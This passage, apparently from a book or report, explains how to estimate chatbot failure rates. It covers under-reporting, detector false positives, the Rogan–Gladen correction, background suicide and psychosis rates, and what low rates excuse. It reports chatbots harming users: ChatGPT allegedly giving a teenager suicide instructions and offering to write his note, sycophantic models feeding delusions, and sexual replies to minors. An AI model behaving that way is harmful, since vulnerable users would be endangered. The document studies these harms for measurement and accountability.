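Most of the calculations so far have assumed that whoever counts the failures recognizes every one. In practice, a company counts the cases that users report or that its software flags, and that number can be wrong in both directions:

recorded cases = true failures × detection probability + false positives

The *detection probability* is the chance that a person or software notices and records a failure that has occurred. A *false positive* is a harmless conversation that a detector flags as a failure.

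Complaint counts are usually lower than the number of failures, because few users who get a bad reply report it. Staff can discard mistaken complaints after reading the conversations, so they need not inflate the count. Automated detectors can overcount failures because they check millions of harmless conversations, where even a tiny error rate can produce more false positives than there are failures.

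### Failures that nobody reports

A failure enters the complaint count only if the user notices and reports it and the company records the report. If a fifth of users notice, one in 20 of those report it and the company records half of the reports, the detection probability is 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.5%, or one in 200.

Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, studied how often users react to chatbot failures. They had language models judge 100,000 English conversations from WildChat, the same public collection that Sheahan and Carroll replayed. A failure was *visible* if the user reacted to it, for example by correcting the chatbot or repeating the request, and *invisible* if the user gave no overt sign of a problem. The models flagged failures in 62,557 conversations. Of these, 79% were invisible, 12% were visible and 9% were mixed, meaning the user objected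 to some problems but not to others.

The 79% figure has several limitations. In about 63% of the conversations, the user wrote only one message and so had no later message in which to object. In longer conversations, 50% of failures were invisible. The chatbots dated from 2023 and 2024, and although newer models failed far less often, their failures were still mostly invisible. The labels are also uncertain, since the AI annotators saw only the transcripts and agreed 75% of the time on whether a failure was invisible. "Failure" is also defined broadly enough to include drifting off topic. An earlier version of the paper counted only conversations where the user's goal went unmet. It found failures in 18% of 168,563 conversations, and 78% of those failures were also invisible.

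So the study doesn't supply a detection probability for dangerous replies. It does make it implausible that complaints capture most failures, since many users who show annoyance in a conversation never contact the company. (A few failures that look invisible in the transcript will come to light later, when the user discovers the mistake or a relative reads the conversation.)

The users most affected may also be the least likely to complain. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) describe how Pinterest estimates the share of views that go to content that breaks its rules. They note that some users don't report harmful content because they were looking for it, and they found only a weak correlation between confirmed user reports and the actual prevalence of violations. Someone whose delusion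 a chatbot has just confirmed has a similar reason not to complain.

Medical researchers have measured under-reporting more directly. Hazell and Shakir (2006), in *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions*, reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries in which side effects found through intensive data collection could be compared with those that had reached an official reporting system. The median under-reporting rate was 94%, so the systems received about one case in 17. In the middle half of the studies, the rate was between 82% and 98%, so estimating the actual number of cases would mean multiplying the reports by about 6 to 50.

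Under-reporting was still high for serious reactions, with a median rate of 85% across 19 studies of particular serious reactions to particular drugs. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study in which the national program had received reports of only 4% of 674 episodes of a life-threatening skin reaction. But it also cites an Australian hospital where 71.6% of patients with severe skin reactions had a report on file. Chatbot companies can't simply apply a figure from medicine, because the conditions for reporting differ. Many drug reports come from clinicians who know what to look for, while a chatbot user may not realize that anything went wrong. But reporting a bad reply can be as easy as clicking a button.

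Suppose a developer has received ten complaints about a particular failure:

| Share of failures that users report | Failures behind ten complaints |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 100 |
| 6 in 100 (the median for drugs) | 167 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100,000 |

Chance adds comparatively little uncertainty. The 95% limits for a count of ten are about 4.8 and 18.4, roughly a factor of two in either direction, while the unknown detection probability spans a factor of 1,000. Complaints are therefore a poor basis for either a claim that a failure is rare or a critic's claim that there must be 100,000 cases.

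Trends in complaints are hard to interpret for the same reason. If complaints rise from 10 to 40 in the month after a newspaper story, the failure may have become four times as common, or users may have learned from the story to recognize and report it.

The correction also applies when nobody complains at all. If the failure rate is *p*, the chance that a conversation produces a recorded failure is *p* × detection probability. The rule of three puts an upper bound on that product, not on *p* itself, so:

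upper bound = 3 ÷ (n × detection probability)

In the working example, the chatbot holds 2.1 billion conversations a week. After a week without complaints, the upper bound on that week's failures is 30 if users report one failure in ten, and 30,000 if they report one in 10,000.

Automated detectors miss failures too. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, examined their own company's food-ordering agent, which had an automated check meant to flag faulty conversations. In a batch of 100 test conversations, the check flagged none, but human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects. In a set of 220 conversations, the language model that scored them noted a suspected bug in 125, but the check passed all 220 because it responded only to crashes and a few fixed rules. This was one small system, so the numbers don't carry over to large chatbots. The detection probability covers every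 step from a failure to the published count, because a failure that a model notes is still missed if the note doesn't feed into the count.

### Why most flags can be wrong

A detection system can also flag safe conversations by mistake. *Precision* is the share of flagged conversations that are unsafe, and *recall* is the share of unsafe conversations that the system flags. In a footnote to its October 2025 figures on users in distress, OpenAI wrote that it has to tolerate some false positives to get useful recall. It compared the task to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

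The accuracy of a detector has two parts. Its *sensitivity* (another name for recall) is the share of real failures that it flags, which is its detection probability. Its *specificity* is the share of harmless conversations that it correctly leaves alone. Suppose that one conversation in 10,000 is a failure, and that a detector has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.9%. In a million conversations, it would produce these results:

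| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless conversations | 1,000 | 998,900 | 999,900 |
| Total | 1,090 | 998,910 | 1,000,000 |

Only 90 of the 1,090 flags, or about 8%, are correct. The raw rate of 1,090 flags per million conversations is about 11 times the true failure rate. At 300 million conversations a day, the detector would flag about 327,000, and 27,000 of those would be actual failures.

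Most of the detector's flags are false alarms, even though it is 99.9% specific. Harmless conversations outnumber failures 9,999 to one here, so wrongly flagging 0.1% of them produces about ten false alarms for every real failure. Someone who concludes from the 99.9% figure that a flag is almost certainly correct commits the *base-rate fallacy*, which is judging a positive result by the test's accuracy while ignoring how rare the condition is.

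The developer could make the detector stricter. If specificity rose to 99.99% and sensitivity fell to 50%, there would be 50 correct flags and 100 false ones, and the raw rate would be only 1.5 times too high. The stricter detector is better for counting failures, but it may well be worse for finding users who need help, because it would miss half the failures.

Whether a detector overcounts failures depends on how common they are. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) derives the failure rate at which missed cases and false alarms cancel out. That rate is the false positive rate divided by the sum of the false positive rate and the miss rate. For the detector in the table, it is 0.1% ÷ (0.1% + 10%), or about 1%. The detector overcounts failures rarer than that and undercounts more common ones. A company that cites a raw detector rate of one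 in a thousand in its defense may therefore be overstating its failure rate.

When violations are rare, missed cases can lower the measured rate by no more than the share of violations missed, but false positives can raise it with no such limit. For this reason, Dobi and colleagues write, Pinterest treats a sudden rise in the measured rate as suspect until staff have rerun the labeling and experts have looked at the most influential cases.

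A published rate limits how many false alarms there could have been. If OpenAI's 0.07% of weekly users is the raw share that its system flagged, the system can't have wrongly flagged more than about 0.07% of users, so its specificity was at least about 99.93%. Even at a specificity of 99.965%, half of the 560,000 people flagged would be false alarms.

### The Rogan–Gladen correction

If the developer knows the detector's sensitivity and specificity, it can work backward from the flags to the true rate. The share of conversations flagged is:

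flagged share = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (flagged share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

This is the *Rogan–Gladen correction*, after Rogan and Gladen (1978), in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, who showed that the share of positive tests is a bad estimate of how common a disease is. In the example, the flagged share is 0.10899%, so:

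(0.0010899 + 0.999 − 1) ÷ (0.9 + 0.999 − 1) = 0.0000899 ÷ 0.899 = 0.0001

The correction recovers the true rate of one in 10,000 exactly, but only because the specificity is exactly right. Suppose the developer has the same flags and is wrong about the specificity by 0.01 percentage points:

| Assumed specificity | Corrected rate | Failures a day |
|---|---|---|
| 99.89% | below zero | none |
| 99.90% | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
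| 99.91% | 1 in 4,700 | 63,000 |

In the first row, the expected false alarms slightly outnumber the detector's flags, so the corrected failure rate is negative. Analysts usually replace this impossible result with zero, as *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does for a detector with a specificity of 96.8%. With that detector, any flagged share below 3.2% becomes zero. Such a zero means that the detector is too crude for the task, and a company that published it as evidence of no failures would badly mislead its audience.

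An error in sensitivity changes the corrected rate much less. If the developer assumed 80% instead of 90%, the rate would be one in 8,900. But when sensitivity is so low that the detector hardly distinguishes failures from harmless conversations, the denominator is close to zero, and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable. Zhang and colleagues point out that the formula had no signal to correct in the food-ordering test, where the check flagged nothing.

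Measuring specificity precisely enough would require people to check about 384,000 harmless conversations, if the false positive rate is 0.1% and they need to know it to within 0.01 percentage points with 95% confidence. If they checked only 10,000, they would expect ten false alarms, and the measured rate would be uncertain by about 0.06 percentage points, six times the error that wiped out the estimate.

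Lee and colleagues provide a confidence interval that accounts for the uncertainty in both error rates, and a company using the correction should publish one. In one of their examples, where a detector with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity marks 30% of answers correct, about 200 human-labeled answers are enough for an interval less than ten percentage points wide. That may be precise enough for comparing two models on a difficult test, but ten percentage points is 1,000 times the failure rate in the working example.

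The correction also assumes that the detector makes errors as often in real traffic as it did in the labeled set. A detector that never flags recipe requests by mistake may wrongly flag fiction about suicide, so its specificity depends on how much of each the sample contains. Dobi and colleagues therefore measure the error rates on a random subset of the sample they use for the estimate.

### Having people check the flags

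For rare failures, removing the false positives is usually better than subtracting an estimate of them. In *two-stage screening*, a fast detector checks every conversation, and a more careful reviewer, often a person, reads only the ones it flags. In the example, reviewers would read 1,090 conversations instead of a million. If they made no mistakes, they would confirm 90 failures, and dividing by the sensitivity of 90% would give the true total of 100. The detector's specificity would then affect only the reviewers' workload, not the estimate.

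The second stage can't recover conversations that the first one discarded. In the study of Claude, the first filter lost nearly 12% of relevant conversations. Reviewers therefore also need to read a random sample of unflagged conversations.

The sample of unflagged conversations has to be large. In the example, only ten of the 998,910 unflagged conversations are failures, so reviewers who read 10,000 of them would probably find none. By the rule of three, up to 3 in 10,000 unflagged conversations could still be failures, or about 300 in total. Adding the 90 confirmed cases gives a range of 90 to 390 failures per million conversations, or 27,000 to 117,000 a day in the working example. The range is wide, but it doesn't depend on an assumption about the detector's sensitivity. Reviewers can narrow it by sampling more of the conversations that the detector almost flagged and then reweighting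 the results. In three policy areas at Pinterest, sampling by risk score made violations 6 to 11 times as common in the sample.

### When the graders disagree

All of this treats human judgment as the truth, although OpenAI's clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. Suppose each response has a correct grade, two graders agree 75% of the time, and each makes independent errors equally often in both directions. Each grader is then wrong about 15% of the time.

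If one such grader reviewed the 1,090 flags, they would confirm about 77 of the 90 failures and also about 146 of the 1,000 harmless conversations. The reported total would be 223, more than twice the true number, even after human review. A majority vote of three graders would bring it down to about 143. (OpenAI's clinicians were grading difficult cases, so reviewers of ordinary flags may do better.)

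A vote among graders helps only if their mistakes are independent, and they may not be. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) reports that three psychiatrists rated 360 AI responses to mental health questions using the same instructions. Their reliability was between 0.09 and 0.30 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, and it was lowest for responses about suicide and self-harm. Some raters were consistently harsher than others, by up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale. Adding more psychiatrists would not settle this disagreement, because it comes from different views about how much risk to accept and how directive a chatbot should be.

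Clearer instructions can help raters agree. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), six clinicians used structured criteria to rate how chatbots handled simulated users at risk of suicide, and their overall reliability was 0.77. The two studies used different materials and rating scales, so the criteria may not account for the whole difference. Even in the second study, 27.5% of the 229 disagreements were between "Best Practice" and "High Potential for Harm," the most common kind. Where experts differ that much, a company should publish the failure rate under both a strict and a lenient reading.

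### What to ask about a published rate

The answers to these questions determine how much a company's failure rate is worth:

- Did the cases come from complaints, software or human reviewers? A rate based on complaints is probably too low, and one based on raw flags may be much too high.
- Did the company correct the rate for errors? If so, what sensitivity and specificity did it use?
- How many known failures and known harmless conversations did it use to measure those, and did they come from the same traffic as the rate? For a failure that occurs once in 10,000 conversations, a few hundred harmless examples are far too few.
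- How many unflagged conversations did people read, and what did they find?
- How often did the graders agree, and how did the company settle their disagreements?
- Did the detector, its threshold or the reporting button change during the period?

OpenAI answers some of these questions in its October 2025 post. It reports how often the clinicians agreed, acknowledges the false positives and warns that small differences in measurement can change the numbers significantly. It does not give the detector's sensitivity or specificity, or say how many unflagged conversations anyone checked, so outsiders can't tell whether 0.07% is too high or too low.

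## Subtracting what would have happened without the chatbot

Some users in crisis would have had the crisis without the chatbot, so even a perfect count of them would not show how many the chatbot had harmed. The *background rate* is how often an outcome, such as a suicide or a first episode of psychosis, occurs among comparable people who do not use the chatbot. Multiplying this rate by the number of users gives the number of cases to expect if the chatbot has no effect.

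The World Health Organization's latest global estimates end in 2021, when about 727,000 people died by suicide, according to WHO's *Mental Health, Brain Health and Substance Use*. That was 8.9 deaths per 100,000 people, after an adjustment for differences in age between populations, as the International Association for Suicide Prevention reported in IASP's *New WHO Suicide Data Reaffirms Urgent Need for Global Prevention Efforts* (2025). If ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users die at the same rate, the expected count is:

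1,200,000,000 × 8.9 ÷ 100,000 = 106,800 a year, or about 2,050 a week

ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so it can't have influenced the 2021 rate. But the rate may have changed since then for other reasons, and the users may not resemble the world's population. Our World in Data's *Suicide rate, 2000 to 2021* (2024) gives WHO-based rates from 6.6 per 100,000 in South America to 11.1 in Europe. About 1,500 users would die by suicide each week at the South American rate, and about 2,600 at the European rate.

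### Sam Altman's version

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did a similar calculation in a September 2025 interview with Tucker Carlson. According to a transcript from The Singju Post (2025), he started from 15,000 suicides a week worldwide and estimated that about 10% of the world was talking to ChatGPT. From this he calculated that about 1,500 people a week used ChatGPT and still killed themselves.

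His numbers are roughly right. The WHO's figure of 727,000 deaths a year is about 14,000 a week, and ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users at the time, close to a tenth of the world's population. Those figures give about 1,400 a week.

Altman said that the people who died had probably talked to ChatGPT about suicide, that "we probably didn't save their lives," and that it could perhaps have given them better advice or been more proactive. He did not conclude that ChatGPT had caused the deaths. But the calculation doesn't support even the claim that these people had talked to it about suicide, because it would give the same 1,500 for a weather app that a tenth of the world used.

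Some press reports repeated the inference. Fortune (2025) wrote that roughly 1,500 people with suicidal thoughts may have spoken to ChatGPT and then killed themselves anyway. ConsumerAffairs' *ChatGPT says it may start alerting authorities when suicide is mentioned* said that as many as 1,500 people a week may be talking about suicide with the chatbot before they die.

Critics raised two objections. *How Many Suicides Because Of ChatGPT?*, in the Malaysian trade publication Marketing Magazine, quoted a psychologist who said that the 1,500 figure "conflates coincidence with causation." That is a fair objection to reading the figure as deaths that ChatGPT caused, but Altman hadn't used it that way. Futurism's *Going on the Record* responded to a later statement, in which Altman defended ChatGPT and attacked the safety record of Tesla's self-driving technology. It accused him of almost dismissing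 the deaths as an inevitable consequence of popularity. Popularity explains why many users die by suicide, but not why a chatbot encouraged one of them, if it did.

### Observed and expected cases

Vaccine safety researchers have a standard method for this problem, because mass vaccination is followed by many illnesses that would have happened anyway. In 2009, when many countries had begun mass vaccination against swine flu, *Importance of background rates of disease in assessment of vaccine safety* (Black et al., 2009) calculated that 397 of every million vaccinated pregnant women would miscarry within a day of the injection by coincidence. Someone who heard about these miscarriages without knowing the background rate could easily conclude that the vaccine was dangerous.

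Serradell, Fretta and colleagues (2025), in *The use of observed-to-expected analyses as a signal detection tool*, describe the method. (The authors work for companies that make COVID-19 vaccines.) It compares the cases that occurred after vaccination with the number to expect without it:

expected cases = people exposed × time window × background rate

The *time window* is the period after exposure in which researchers count cases. If the observed number is well above the expected number, the vaccine may be responsible. *Rare cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome after COVID-19 vaccination*, a German study of a rare nerve disorder, divides the observed number of cases by the expected number and treats the ratio as a warning if its whole 95% interval is above 1. Further studies then have to establish the cause.

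The window should match the time that the harm takes to appear. *RSV Vaccination Programme for Older Adults*, a Scottish study, counted seizures from day 0 to day 6 after vaccination and other conditions from day 1 to day 28. A window that is too short misses delayed cases, and one that is too long adds coincidental cases that make the real ones hard to detect. Suppose that 1.2 billion people each have one conversation with a chatbot, and that these conversations cause 30 suicides, all within a day. About 290 people would have died by suicide that day anyway, with a standard deviation of 17, so 30 more would be noticeable but not conclusive. In a 28-day window, about 8,200 would have died by suicide anyway, with a standard deviation of 90, so the extra 30 would be too few to detect.

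A vaccination happens on a particular date, but many people use a chatbot every day. Each use restarts the 28-day window, so they have no later period without exposure to compare it with. For a harm that builds up over months of conversation, there is no obvious window to use.

The observed and expected cases must also count the same thing. Digital Trends, relaying a Wall Street Journal report of October 2026, mentions at least seven suicides in 2025 linked to long ChatGPT conversations. At the WHO suicide rate, about 71,000 of 800 million users would have died by suicide in a year. Dividing seven by 71,000 would wrongly suggest that ChatGPT prevents almost all suicides among its users, because the seven are only the deaths that somebody connected to ChatGPT, while the 71,000 are all the suicides expected among its users. A valid comparison would need the actual number of users who died by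 suicide, and a chatbot company doesn't normally learn that a user has died.

Comparisons with a background rate also fail when the reports and the rate use different definitions. Serradell and colleagues describe a regulator that asked a company to include sepsis in its search for a rare inflammatory syndrome. The syndrome affects about 0.5 to 2 children per 100,000 a year after a COVID-19 infection, while sepsis affects 300 to 600 adults per 100,000, so the comparison became meaningless. The same mistake is easy to make with "AI psychosis," a loose name for delusions or mania linked to chatbot use. If reports include people who only developed odd theories, a researcher can't compare them with the background rate of diagnosed psychosis.

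### When users differ from everyone else

People who use a chatbot may already have had a higher or lower risk than the general population. Those who talk to it about suicide surely had a higher risk, since many started the conversation because they were in distress. Comparing their death rate with the general population's would make almost any chatbot look deadly, just as comparing patients with healthy people would make hospitals look deadly.

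Adjusting for age and sex is the usual first remedy, but Li, Lai and colleagues (2021) found in *Bias, Precision and Timeliness of Historical (Background) Rate Comparison Methods* that it often isn't enough. They tested background-rate comparisons on American medical records for four groups of vaccines, using 93 *negative controls*, which are outcomes that the vaccines could not plausibly cause. A good method should flag about 5% of these by chance. The comparisons flagged between 20% and 100%, depending on the vaccine and database. Even after adjustment for age and sex, 12 of 13 analyses flagged at least 40%. The method rarely missed the effects that the researchers simulated by adding cases to the data, so its main fault was false alarms.

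Negative controls could help with chatbots too. If heavy users of a chatbot had higher rates of both suicide and appendicitis than other people, the two groups probably differ in ways that have nothing to do with the chatbot. Li and colleagues used their negative controls to correct the comparisons, which reduced false alarms to about the intended level but made the method miss more real effects.

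Serradell and colleagues report that manufacturers' observed-versus-expected analyses did not uncover any new safety concerns during the pandemic. They found the method more useful for examining suspicions raised in other ways. Those companies knew roughly how many doses people had received and had a reporting system run by regulators, whereas researchers studying chatbots have no comparable estimate of use and no such reporting system.

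### How large an excess could go unnoticed

Even if researchers had all of this information, including the exact background rate and every suicide among the 1.2 billion users, chance would still hide a modest effect. The standard deviation around an average of 2,050 weekly deaths is about 45 (the square root of 2,050), so roughly 95% of weeks would have between 1,960 and 2,140 deaths without any change in the underlying risk. If the chatbot caused 40 deaths a week, the average would rise to 2,090, but about one week in five would have at least that many deaths even without the chatbot's effect.

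Counting for longer helps:

| Period | Expected suicides | Normal variation (95%) | Smallest excess that stands out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 2,050 | ± 89 | 89 a week |
| 13 weeks | 26,700 | ± 320 | 25 a week |
| 1 year | 106,800 | ± 640 | 12 a week |

The 12 a week in the last row is far too low, because it was calculated as if the background rate were known exactly. Between 2019 and 2021, the global rate fell from 9.0 to 8.9 per 100,000. Among 1.2 billion people, that is a change of 1,200 deaths a year, or 23 a week, almost twice the smallest excess that could be detected with a year of perfect counting. Critics therefore can't use the 2,050 as evidence of harm, nor can a company cite the lack of a visible rise in suicides as evidence that its chatbot causes none.

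### Estimates of chatbot-linked psychosis

Psychosis is harder to count than suicide, and most of the evidence consists of individual case reports. A few people have tried to find a denominator. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, surveyed his readers in 2025 and published the results in *In Search Of AI Psychosis*. He asked whether they or any of their family, co-workers or 100 closest friends had shown signs of AI psychosis. He didn't reveal the topic in advance, so that people with a story to tell would not be more likely to respond.

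He received 4,156 responses, which described 77 cases. Assuming that each respondent had 150 people in the "close" group, the calculation is:

77 ÷ (4,156 × 150) = 77 ÷ 623,400, or about 1 in 8,100

Alexander rounded this to one in 10,000 people a year, since chatbots had been popular for only about a year. He then read the 66 descriptions that were clear enough to classify. Six did not seem psychotic. Of the other 60:

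- 19 people had a psychotic illness before they used the chatbot;
- 19 had another major risk factor, such as drug use or an obsession with conspiracy theories;
- 16 had no known risk factors and had become somewhat eccentric;
- 6 had no known risk factors and seemed fully psychotic.

If only the last group counts, the estimate falls to one in 100,000.

To test the method, he also asked respondents how many people close to them had an identical twin or were named Michael. The answers implied 0.3% for twins and 1.2% for Michaels; the true figures are about 0.4% and 1.3%. This match is good evidence that 150 is a reasonable guess for the size of the group. It is weaker evidence about psychosis, because people know a friend's name but may not know that the friend is delusional, or may mistake an enthusiasm for an illness. Alexander acknowledged that the survey would miss hidden cases and that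 his readers are unusual, and he offered the result only as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

His denominator also includes people who never use chatbots, and the survey has no comparison group. Suppose 25 in every 100,000 people develop psychosis for the first time in an ordinary year. If a chatbot causes one more case, the rate rises by 4%. If one of the 25 happened to be using a chatbot when the illness began, the rate doesn't change, but a friend answering the survey might describe both cases in the same way.

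Psychiatric records give a more reliable diagnosis. Aarhus University's *New research* summarizes a Danish study in which researchers searched the notes of 53,974 patients in one region's psychiatric services for "chatbot," "ChatGPT" and common misspellings. The notes covered September 2022 to June 2025. Those of 38 patients suggested that chatbot use might have made their illness worse, most often by feeding delusions. That is about one patient in 1,400, but all the patients studied were already in psychiatric care, so the rate can't be assumed to hold for the general public.

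The Danish figure could be too low, because staff did not routinely ask patients about chatbots. The senior researcher, Søren Dinesen Østergaard, called the cases "the tip of the iceberg" in NR Times' *AI chatbots may worsen mental illness, study warns*. He also thought part of the increase over time came from greater awareness among staff. The figure could also be too high, because a note connecting a chatbot with a delusion does not establish that the patient would have been healthier without the chatbot.

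A newer study, *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting* (2026), searched records at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee from December 2022 to April 2026. It found 73 patients with psychosis whose records mentioned AI in a relevant way. Three raters judged that 28 had AI psychosis, and 17 of those were in their first psychotic episode. In 18, the chatbot seemed to have amplified an existing problem. Another 28 patients had delusions about AI but no documented conversations with it. AI can become the subject of a delusion without having caused it, as television and satellites did before.

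Most of the Vanderbilt cases came after GPT-4o's release in May 2024, and the study connects this with the model's sycophancy. But more than half of the search period also came after the release, and ChatGPT's audience grew throughout, so we would expect more cases in the later months anyway. The study gives no rate per user.

Smaller counts are even harder to convert into rates. JMIR Publications' *The Society of Digital Psychiatry AI Psychosis Survey Results* reports that a third of the mental health professionals who responded in early 2026 had encountered AI psychosis. The survey had only 97 submissions, probably from people interested in the subject, and each professional sees many patients. Becker's Behavioral Health's *Clinicians link AI chatbot use to patient destabilization* gives two examples from The New York Times. A forensic psychiatrist in California found that chatbots intensified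 the delusions of two of about 30 people she evaluated after violent felony charges, and a psychologist at Vanderbilt saw seven patients in a year whose delusions grew after long conversations with AI. Some of those seven may be among the 28 in the Vanderbilt study, so adding the two numbers could count people twice.

None of these studies can determine the direction of causation. Karthik Sarma, who is studying chat logs at the University of California, San Francisco, calls this a "chicken and egg" problem in the university's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*, because heavy chatbot use might be a symptom of psychosis as well as a cause. *The Parallel Consultation*, a 2026 review, concludes that existing reports cannot establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis. The numbers support, at most, the claim that noticeable cases are uncommon. Nobody has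 measured how many of them would not have happened without a chatbot.

### What the chatbot caused and what it wrote

The background rate weakens the claim "the chatbot caused this death." If 2,090 users die in a week and 2,050 would have died anyway, the chatbot caused about 40 of the deaths, or 2%. Someone who knew only that a person had used the chatbot and then died should therefore put the chance that it was responsible at around 2%. (This takes the simplest case, in which the chatbot prevents no deaths.)

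A transcript is direct evidence of what the chatbot wrote, whatever the background rate. If the chatbot gave a suicidal person instructions, that was a failure even if the person survived or would have died without them.

Both claims appear in the lawsuit that the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine brought against OpenAI. The family's lawyer told PolitiFact that ChatGPT was the last thing Adam talked to before he died. This alone is weak evidence that ChatGPT caused his death, because among hundreds of millions of regular users, some will always have used it shortly before a suicide. The lawyer also said that ChatGPT had provided instructions, offered to write a suicide note and told Adam, "You don't owe your parents your survival." Those messages are much stronger evidence. They also bear on cause, because the 2% applies only when nothing else is known about a death, and not when a person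 received instructions and then followed them.

OpenAI replied that the lawsuit quoted selected parts of the chats, and said in a court filing that ChatGPT had directed Adam to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. Those referrals matter for judging the conversations as a whole and for deciding what caused the death, but the other messages are still part of the transcript.

Researchers can also study a chatbot's answers without waiting for anyone to come to harm. Elaine Shen and colleagues gave several versions of ChatGPT prompts that a person with psychosis might write. According to Psychiatric News, every version gave inappropriate or only partly appropriate answers at a rate the researchers considered unacceptable in health care. The test needed no background rate because it measured answers rather than illness. For the same reason, it can't be used to estimate how many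 people became ill.

### Harms prevented

A chatbot may also prevent some deaths, by persuading a person to call a hotline or by helping them get through a bad night. Altman told Carlson that he hears all day about lives that ChatGPT has saved. His figure of 1,500 counts only people who died, so it can't be used to confirm or refute those accounts.

The effect on the total number of deaths is:

net effect = deaths caused − deaths prevented

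If the chatbot caused 100 deaths a week and prevented 150, the expected number would fall from 2,050 to 2,000. It would also be 2,000 if the chatbot caused none and prevented 50. So even a clear drop in suicides among users would not show that the chatbot had harmed nobody. (Whether 150 lives saved could excuse 100 deaths is a moral question.)

A death may leave a transcript, a grieving family and a lawsuit, but a person who changes their mind about suicide may never tell anyone, so prevented deaths are easy to overlook. Surveys of satisfied users have the opposite bias, because people who have died can't respond.

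The evidence on benefits is mostly about how people feel. In *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support*, participants generally found chatbots helpful, valued being able to reach them at any time, and seldom reported bad experiences. However, most of the psychology students in the survey would not recommend chatbots for mental health, and according to the paper, feeling helped does not prove that a chatbot improves a mental health condition. In the Danish records, 32 patients seemed to use chatbots constructively, such as for companionship or to learn about their illness, compared with the 38 whose use seemed harmful. Neither number measures how much better or worse anyone became, and staff may be more likely to write down a problem than a pleasant conversation.

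The evidence of benefit is somewhat better for chatbots built for therapy. *The AWARE Framework for Assessing Patients’ Use of AI* cites evaluations in which Woebot, Wysa and similar programs showed potential benefits for depression and anxiety, but describes the research as preliminary. Those results may not apply to a general-purpose product like ChatGPT, and a lower anxiety score does not show that a suicide was prevented. Research on harms has similar gaps. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* covers 119 articles, many of which discuss possible harms in theory, test chatbots on written scenarios or report correlations between heavy use and symptoms. None of this research gives a number for either term in the formula.

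A randomized comparison would come closest. If a developer gave a new safety feature to a random half of its users, both halves would have the same background rate, so any difference beyond chance would be the feature's effect. Counting suicide attempts would make the study more sensitive than counting deaths. There are about 20 attempts for every death, according to WHO figures in The Star's *One in 100 deaths worldwide linked to suicide* (2025), so the study could detect a percentage change about four and a half times smaller (√20 ≈ 4.5). The real gain would be smaller, because many attempts never reach a hospital and one person may make several. The developer would also need users' consent to link their accounts to medical records. Even then, the experiment would measure the effect of the feature, not the effect of having a chatbot compared with having none.

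## Deciding what rarity excuses

Rarity supports some of the defense's five possible conclusions much better than others. A well-measured low rate is good evidence that a typical user will not encounter the failure, and it is the right basis for comparing a product with its rivals. It is weaker evidence that the failure harms few people or that the developer took due care, and it is almost no evidence that the product is free of systematic faults.

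### "A typical user will not meet the failure"

The rarity of failures best supports the conclusion that any one user is unlikely to experience one. In the working example, a user's risk is about one in 900 a year. For someone deciding whether to use the chatbot, that number is more useful than the total of 110,000 failures a year.

The company needs a rate per user over a stated period. Meta's figure for sexual content was one in 5,000 responses to users under 18. A teenager who receives 25 responses a week, about ChatGPT's average in mid-2025, would get 1,300 a year, of which an expected 0.26 would be sexual. If these occurred at random, about 23% of teenagers would get at least one within a year. The real share is probably lower, because such responses tend to cluster in the same conversations, but the risk per user may still be significant when the rate per response looks negligible.

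An average can also hide a group at much higher risk. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, describes such a case in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). In the late 1990s, the risk of dying from gas use was one in 1.51 million a year, averaged over the whole population. HSE took enforcement action anyway, because some landlords were skipping cheap safety checks and putting their tenants, often young people, at greater risk. A chatbot company could likewise be right that harm is rare for the typical user while a small group of people in crisis faces a far higher risk.

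### "The failure harms few people"

Many bad replies harm nobody, because the user spots the mistake or ignores the advice. But the number of people harmed depends on how many failures occur and how dangerous each one is:

expected number harmed = count × chance that a failure harms someone

Suppose a chatbot has 300 million conversations a day. If it makes a trivial mistake in one conversation in a thousand, and one in a million of those mistakes injures someone, there are 300,000 mistakes and an average of 0.3 injuries a day. If it gives dangerous medical advice in one conversation in a million, and one in 100 of those replies leads to an injury, there are 300 failures and an average of three injuries a day. The second kind of failure is a thousand times rarer but injures ten times as many people.

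A company therefore can't support this conclusion with a rate alone. It needs the count, corrected for unreported failures, and some estimate of severity. The chance that a dangerous reply leads to harm is usually the least certain number in the calculation.

### "The product is safer than its rivals"

When chatbots of different sizes are compared, the company is right to insist on the rate, and a critic who compares counts is being unfair. A chatbot with 300 million conversations a day and 300 failures has five times as many failures as one with 30 million conversations and 60 failures. But the larger chatbot fails in one conversation in a million, and the smaller one fails in one in 500,000. If all the larger chatbot's users moved to the smaller one and the rates stayed the same, they would have 600 failures a day instead of 300.

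Two companies' failure rates are comparable only if both companies use the same unit, define failure the same way and detect the same share of failures. Google's one in 7 million searches and Snap's one in 10,000 responses do not meet these conditions, so nobody can use these rates to rank the two products.

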